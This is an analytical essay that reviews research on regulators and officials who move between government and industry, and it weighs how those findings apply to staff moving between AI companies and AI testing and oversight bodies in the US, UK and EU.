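Examiners and trial lawyers mostly apply rules that other people wrote. Duchin and Wang studied agency leaders, who also control what rules their agencies make. They traced the careers of people who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022, though they report the number of people as roughly 500 in one place and 1,338 in another. They call a leader a "revolving-door regulator" if he or she worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after the top job. Nearly half of the leaders in an average year met this definition.

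Under these leaders, agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year and imposed penalties worth 486% more. The comparison controls for lasting differences between agencies, such as some always imposing larger fines, and for changes that affected all agencies in a given year. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who move between regulators and industry generally go easy on business.

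The second figure is large enough to call for caution, however. Agencies in the sample each imposed an average of $171 million a year in penalties, and a few enormous settlements can dominate such totals. Duchin and Wang credit each penalty to whoever led the agency on the day it was imposed, but large cases take years, so a new leader may get credit for a predecessor's investigation. Presidents may also pick leaders with business experience for agencies they expect to be busy.

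The definition also makes it impossible to tell whether past or future jobs matter more, since a leader must have had both. And it counts any private-sector work, even for employers unconnected to the agency. After leaving, 58% of all the leaders worked as consultants at some point.

Revolving-door leaders were also 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity, which Duchin and Wang measured by counting words, binding terms such as "must", and logical connectors such as "if" and "or". The increase in the number of important rules was smaller, at 17%, and statistically weaker. They think these leaders may be building "bureaucratic capital", meaning knowledge and contacts that become more valuable as regulation becomes harder to navigate. This is close to the regulatory schooling hypothesis. But a longer rule may simply close loopholes, and these counts don't distinguish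 useful detail from needless complexity.

*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) reports the same main findings about agency leaders. By then, Joseph Kalmenovitz, whose study of federal salaries found signs of leniency among SEC staff, had joined the project as a co-author.

### What firms do with the skill they hire

Some firms use a former official's skill to reduce their risk. Emery and Faccio cite research by Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017), who found that financial firms became less risky after appointing a former financial regulator, partly because they did more to manage risk.

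Emery and Faccio's own results on government contracts are less encouraging. These contracts involve buying goods and services, not regulating an industry, but their timing can help show why a firm hired an official. A firm that hires an official as a reward for past favours should win more contracts before the appointment, while one that hires for knowledge or contacts should win more afterwards.

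Firms that appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years were 74% to 87% more likely to win a contract from that agency in each year after the appointment than they had been three or more years before it. Appointing officials who had been out of government for longer brought no such gain, which suggests that firms want current knowledge or current contacts.

But firms were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the appointment, which is consistent with the job being a reward. Emery and Faccio doubt this explanation because the increase was no greater for presidential appointees, who have the most power to grant favours, and because a firm may hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won. Their doubts are reasonable but do not rule it out, since an official could steer a contract to a firm without being a presidential appointee.

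The extra contracts were expensive. After appointing a former official, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, so firms were probably not just hiring experts to handle unusually difficult work. In a 2025 summary for ProMarket, Emery and Faccio suggest that someone who knows an agency well can help a firm bid low, win the contract and raise the price later. They estimate the cost to taxpayers at nearly $30 billion between 2000 and 2018.

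## Why the findings conflict, and which of them apply to AI oversight

Some of the conflict between these studies disappears once it is clear what each one compared.

| Study | Whose behaviour | Compared with | Career stage | Measure | What the design cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners who joined law firms | The same examiners' decisions on other firms' applications | Before leaving | Share of applications granted | Effects of job prospects on an examiner's treatment of all firms alike |
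| deHaan and colleagues | SEC trial lawyers | Lawyers who stayed or joined less specialised firms | Before leaving, once the SEC had brought charges | Damages, criminal proceedings, charges against chief executives | Dropped investigations and favours to a future employer |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators as a workforce | Other agencies, states and years | Joining and leaving | Staff moves against counts of severe enforcement actions | Any one examiner's decisions |
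| Cohen | FCC commissioners | Other commissioners, and their own earlier votes | Before leaving | Votes for or against industry | Favours to one company, and matters that never came to a vote |
| Blanes i Vidal and colleagues | Lobbyists who had worked for senators | The same lobbyists before the senator left office | After leaving | Lobbying revenue | Conduct in office, and whether policy changed |

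The lobbyist study does not contradict the SEC study, because an official can be strict in office and still sell contacts afterwards. The findings that do conflict are about how officials behave before they leave.

### Strict on average, lenient to one firm

Suppose an official at an invented agency sets penalties in 100 cases. In 95 of them, the penalty is 10% above the norm, meaning what a typical colleague would have imposed. The other 5 involve the official's future employer, and there the penalty is 40% below the norm. If the norm is the same in every case, the official's average is

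(95 × 1.10 + 5 × 0.60) ÷ 100 = 1.075

or 7.5% above the norm. But the future employer pays only 0.60 ÷ 1.10 = 0.545 times as much as the official's other targets, or about 45% less. A researcher who compared officials' averages would conclude that this one was strict. A researcher who made a within-official comparison would find favouritism. Both would be right.

The Moody's analysts in Kempf's study fit this pattern because they were accurate but selectively lenient. According to an article from the business school Chicago Booth, Kempf had few cases of analysts rating a future employer, and she thinks the revolving door may do more good than harm. The hypothetical official also brings in more money than a typical colleague would. But agencies also use penalties to deter misconduct, and a firm that expects a 45% discount has less to fear than its competitors.

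The official's average depends on how many cases involve the future employer. With 20 such cases instead of 5, it would equal the norm, and with more than 20, the official would look lenient on both measures. The two kinds of study should therefore disagree less often in industries with only a few large firms.

Hidden decisions can distort the average further. If the official quietly dropped 3 of the 5 investigations into the future employer, the remaining 97 penalties would average 9% above the norm, so the largest favours would make the official look stricter. deHaan acknowledged to Chicago Booth that SEC lawyers might also have picked the cases that were easiest to win. Patent examiners cannot easily choose their cases, which is a good reason to trust the patent study more on favouritism.

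### What employers want, and who gets hired

Employers also had different reasons to hire these officials. A patent law firm benefits immediately when an examiner grants its client's application. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants a skilled litigator. In the cases studied, the SEC lawyers never faced their future employers, so their toughness didn't hurt those firms. If the lawyers had regularly faced those firms, they might have behaved more like the patent examiners.

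The same article describes Ben Lourie's research on equity analysts, who advise investors on shares. In the year before they joined a company they covered, these analysts gave it more favourable forecasts and recommendations and downgraded its competitors. Lourie does not call this a quid pro quo. He points out that a company knows what an analyst thinks of it and has little reason to hire a critic. Favourable opinions could therefore lead to a job even if no analyst changed a forecast to get it.

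The evidence that job prospects change conduct is stronger for favouritism than for strictness. Patent examiners and FCC commissioners became more favourable as a job became more likely or closer, whereas the SEC and bank results have other plausible explanations. This imbalance comes partly from the methods, because comparing an official's cases with each other cannot reveal extra effort that the official puts into all of them. To detect that effort, researchers have to check whether officials' work improves when more jobs are available. Chicago Booth reports some evidence of this from the Moody's analysts Kempf studied, who performed better when investment banks were hiring more. A strong job market seems to have increased favouritism at the patent office and effort at Moody's.

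In the patent study's best test of motive, examiners favoured firms near their old universities, but this result also has a rival explanation. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found that credit analysts similarly gave higher ratings to municipal bond issuers from their home states, and that analysts who had moved away were more lenient than those who still lived there. Kimberly Cornaggia thinks the most likely cause is "memory bias", in which people remember happy things about a place they have left. This could explain the patent result if the examiners who left the patent office were also the most attached to their university towns. It would not explain why favouritism towards future employers was greater in years of strong job growth.

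To favour a firm, an official also needs discretion over decisions that affect it. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, argue that SEC staff have little chance to trade favours because they work in teams and several levels of superiors review their work. Cox and Thomas worry more about the heads of the SEC's divisions, who decide what the staff work on. Until the early 1980s the agency usually filled these posts by promoting its own staff, but from the late 1990s it increasingly recruited from the private sector.

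Their argument would help explain why researchers found leniency at the patent office, where review is mostly a formality, but not among SEC trial lawyers, who work in teams. But team review is not a complete safeguard, since the SEC accountants who missed errors in their former audit firms' work also worked in teams.

### Whether "it depends" is a testable answer

Eckstein and colleagues conclude that the effects of the revolving door depend on the agency, the official's seniority and the new job, among other things. Their data, summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cover 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies. Of these, 495 had worked in government, including 65 at the Federal Reserve and 13 at the SEC. Few or none came from the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Trade Commission. Only 128 of the 495 had moved to a company in the sector they had worked on in government.

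These numbers are useful evidence against the idea that every agency supplies staff to the industry it regulates, but they measure job moves rather than regulatory decisions. Eckstein and colleagues rely on earlier research to argue that the effects vary, including the patent study for capture and Palmer and Schneer's work on former congressional officials for human capital.

The claim that the revolving door's effect depends on circumstances fits any result unless researchers specify in advance which feature matters and in which direction. The mechanisms suggest that favouritism should be greatest where one official decides alone, outsiders cannot easily judge the decision, and the likely employer is a party to the case. They also suggest that general strictness should be greatest where employers can see an official's record and want someone who can handle similar cases.

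Comparing the patent office with the SEC cannot test these predictions, because the two agencies differ in discretion, pay and likely employers. A change within one agency would be a better test. If the patent office introduced a serious second review in some technical groups but not in others, favouritism should fall in the groups with the new review. If favouritism did not fall there, discretion would matter less than Cox and Thomas suppose. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a change of this kind when they studied SEC attorneys before and after the one-year lobbying ban began to apply to them.

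### Staff moves between AI companies and government

The US government's testing body for advanced AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British institute dates from November 2023, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes its original task as evaluating leading models before release. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine the makers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

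The best-documented move from industry into government lasted less than a week. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the American centre. It then replaced him with Chris Fall (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post story, officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Fall resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

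Outbound moves are easier to find. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, the main drafter of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. By August 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) had counted 98 senior Biden administration officials who had gone to the AI industry. By the group's later count, OpenAI had hired 22 of them.

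These lists are not evidence that anyone made a different decision in office. The tracker covers officials from across the executive branch, many of whom may never have handled a decision about an AI company, and its definition of the industry includes venture capital and consulting firms. It also has no comparison group. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that cuts to the civil service may have pushed some people out. Someone who loses a job this way may join an AI company without having planned to. The same problem would affect a study of the testing centre itself, because most of its staff were still on probation when layoffs threatened it in early 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

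Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers. Chief AI officers manage their agencies' own use of AI rather than regulating the industry. There is much less public evidence about staff moves at the UK institute and the EU AI Office, or about how far their pay falls short of AI companies'.

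### How writers on AI have used the evidence

Writers on AI governance mostly cite research on the revolving door to show that a risk exists. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, list the revolving door among 15 ways industry can influence policy, citing the patent study. They also held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy, and they disagreed about whether the revolving door mattered yet.

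Some interviewees told Wei and colleagues that the revolving door was not currently a major issue in AI, while others expected it to grow once governments had AI rules to enforce. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unlikely to join it after working in government. Another recalled that a top aide to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The sequence is suggestive, but, as with Baker's move to Comcast, we can't tell from it what would have happened without the hire.

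Other works draw on the general literature about regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó for the risk that people hired from industry will bias regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists hiring former regulators as one way concentrated industries gain influence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the Dublin research group AIAL, argues that large AI companies have in some cases benefited from employing former policymakers.

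These are reasonable warnings, but the general literature does not settle how AI officials would behave. The patent study suggests they would favour a future employer, and the SEC study suggests that some would be tougher than their colleagues. The better guide is the study whose setting more closely resembles AI oversight.

### Where the comparisons hold and where they fail

The SEC is the closest match for the EU AI Office because both can penalise named companies. But the SEC lawyers' likely next employers were law firms, whereas an AI official might go directly to a company under investigation.

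American testers have no such powers, although their superiors do. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The testers are more like Kempf's credit analysts, whose assessments matter because other people act on them. The comparison is imperfect because investors can see a credit rating and later learn whether it was right, while the American centre has stopped publishing its reports. The government has also kept private the terms of its voluntary framework for reviewing new models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

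Voluntary testing creates a separate pressure towards leniency. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which control its terms. An evaluator might therefore soften a report to keep access to a company's next model, even with no interest in working there. A researcher could easily mistake this leniency for the effect of hoping for a job there.

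The testers also don't produce anything like the patent office's million recorded decisions. The FCC is the closest match here, since a few people handled a few important cases. But each FCC commissioner cast a public vote, while a team of testers may produce a single report that does not show who argued for what.

The FCC is also the nearest comparison for the number of possible employers, because a few large companies dominated much of what it regulated. If a tester dealt equally often with five AI companies, a future employer would account for 20% of the tester's cases. At that share, the invented official's strictness and favouritism cancel out, so an average would reveal neither. Cohen's measure of support for industry as a whole would miss a tester who favoured one AI company over its rivals. Lourie's study of equity analysts, who downgraded their future employers' competitors, is more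 relevant to that risk.

The bank regulators are the best match on scarce expertise, since they struggled to keep their most educated staff. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) reports that most American experts in AI security work outside government, where federal teams are small and overextended. But banks often want former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, while an AI company may want research skills that a tester had before joining the government. Someone with those skills could probably get a job in industry whatever they decided in office. This weakens the motive to win over a future employer, whether by being lenient or by being tough.

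Exit rules also do more harm when qualified people are scarce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that cooling-off periods could make recruitment harder. It calls excluding everyone with past ties to these companies impractical and undesirable. The existing one-year ban for senior US officials would do little to stop technical staff from joining AI companies, because it restricts contact with their former agency but still lets them do research for a company.

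None of the five main studies measured the effect of owning shares in a regulated company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on advanced AI hold such shares, and recommends that lead auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they audit. Recent employees could instead do narrow technical work as subcontractors. The closest earlier evidence is on SEC accountants who reviewed clients of their former audit firms. Their bias faded over several years, but shareholders keep a financial interest until they sell their shares.

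The same accounting study is the best match for testers who come from AI companies. It suggests that someone from Anthropic should test other companies' models for the first few years. A small team may not have enough people for that, and a director cannot step aside so easily. Mary Jo White came to the SEC from a law firm with large financial clients, and Cox and Thomas recount that she had to withdraw from more than four dozen cases while she chaired the agency. Critics said this delayed some settlements and led to a lighter punishment in at least one case.

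The Burns case raises a political risk that the accounting study does not address. Officials who can lose their jobs over past ties to a company may treat that company harshly to prove their independence. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes a related danger, that the government will use its oversight powers to coerce companies. A study of testers' decisions would have to separate the pressure to prove independence from sympathy for a former employer and hope of a future job.
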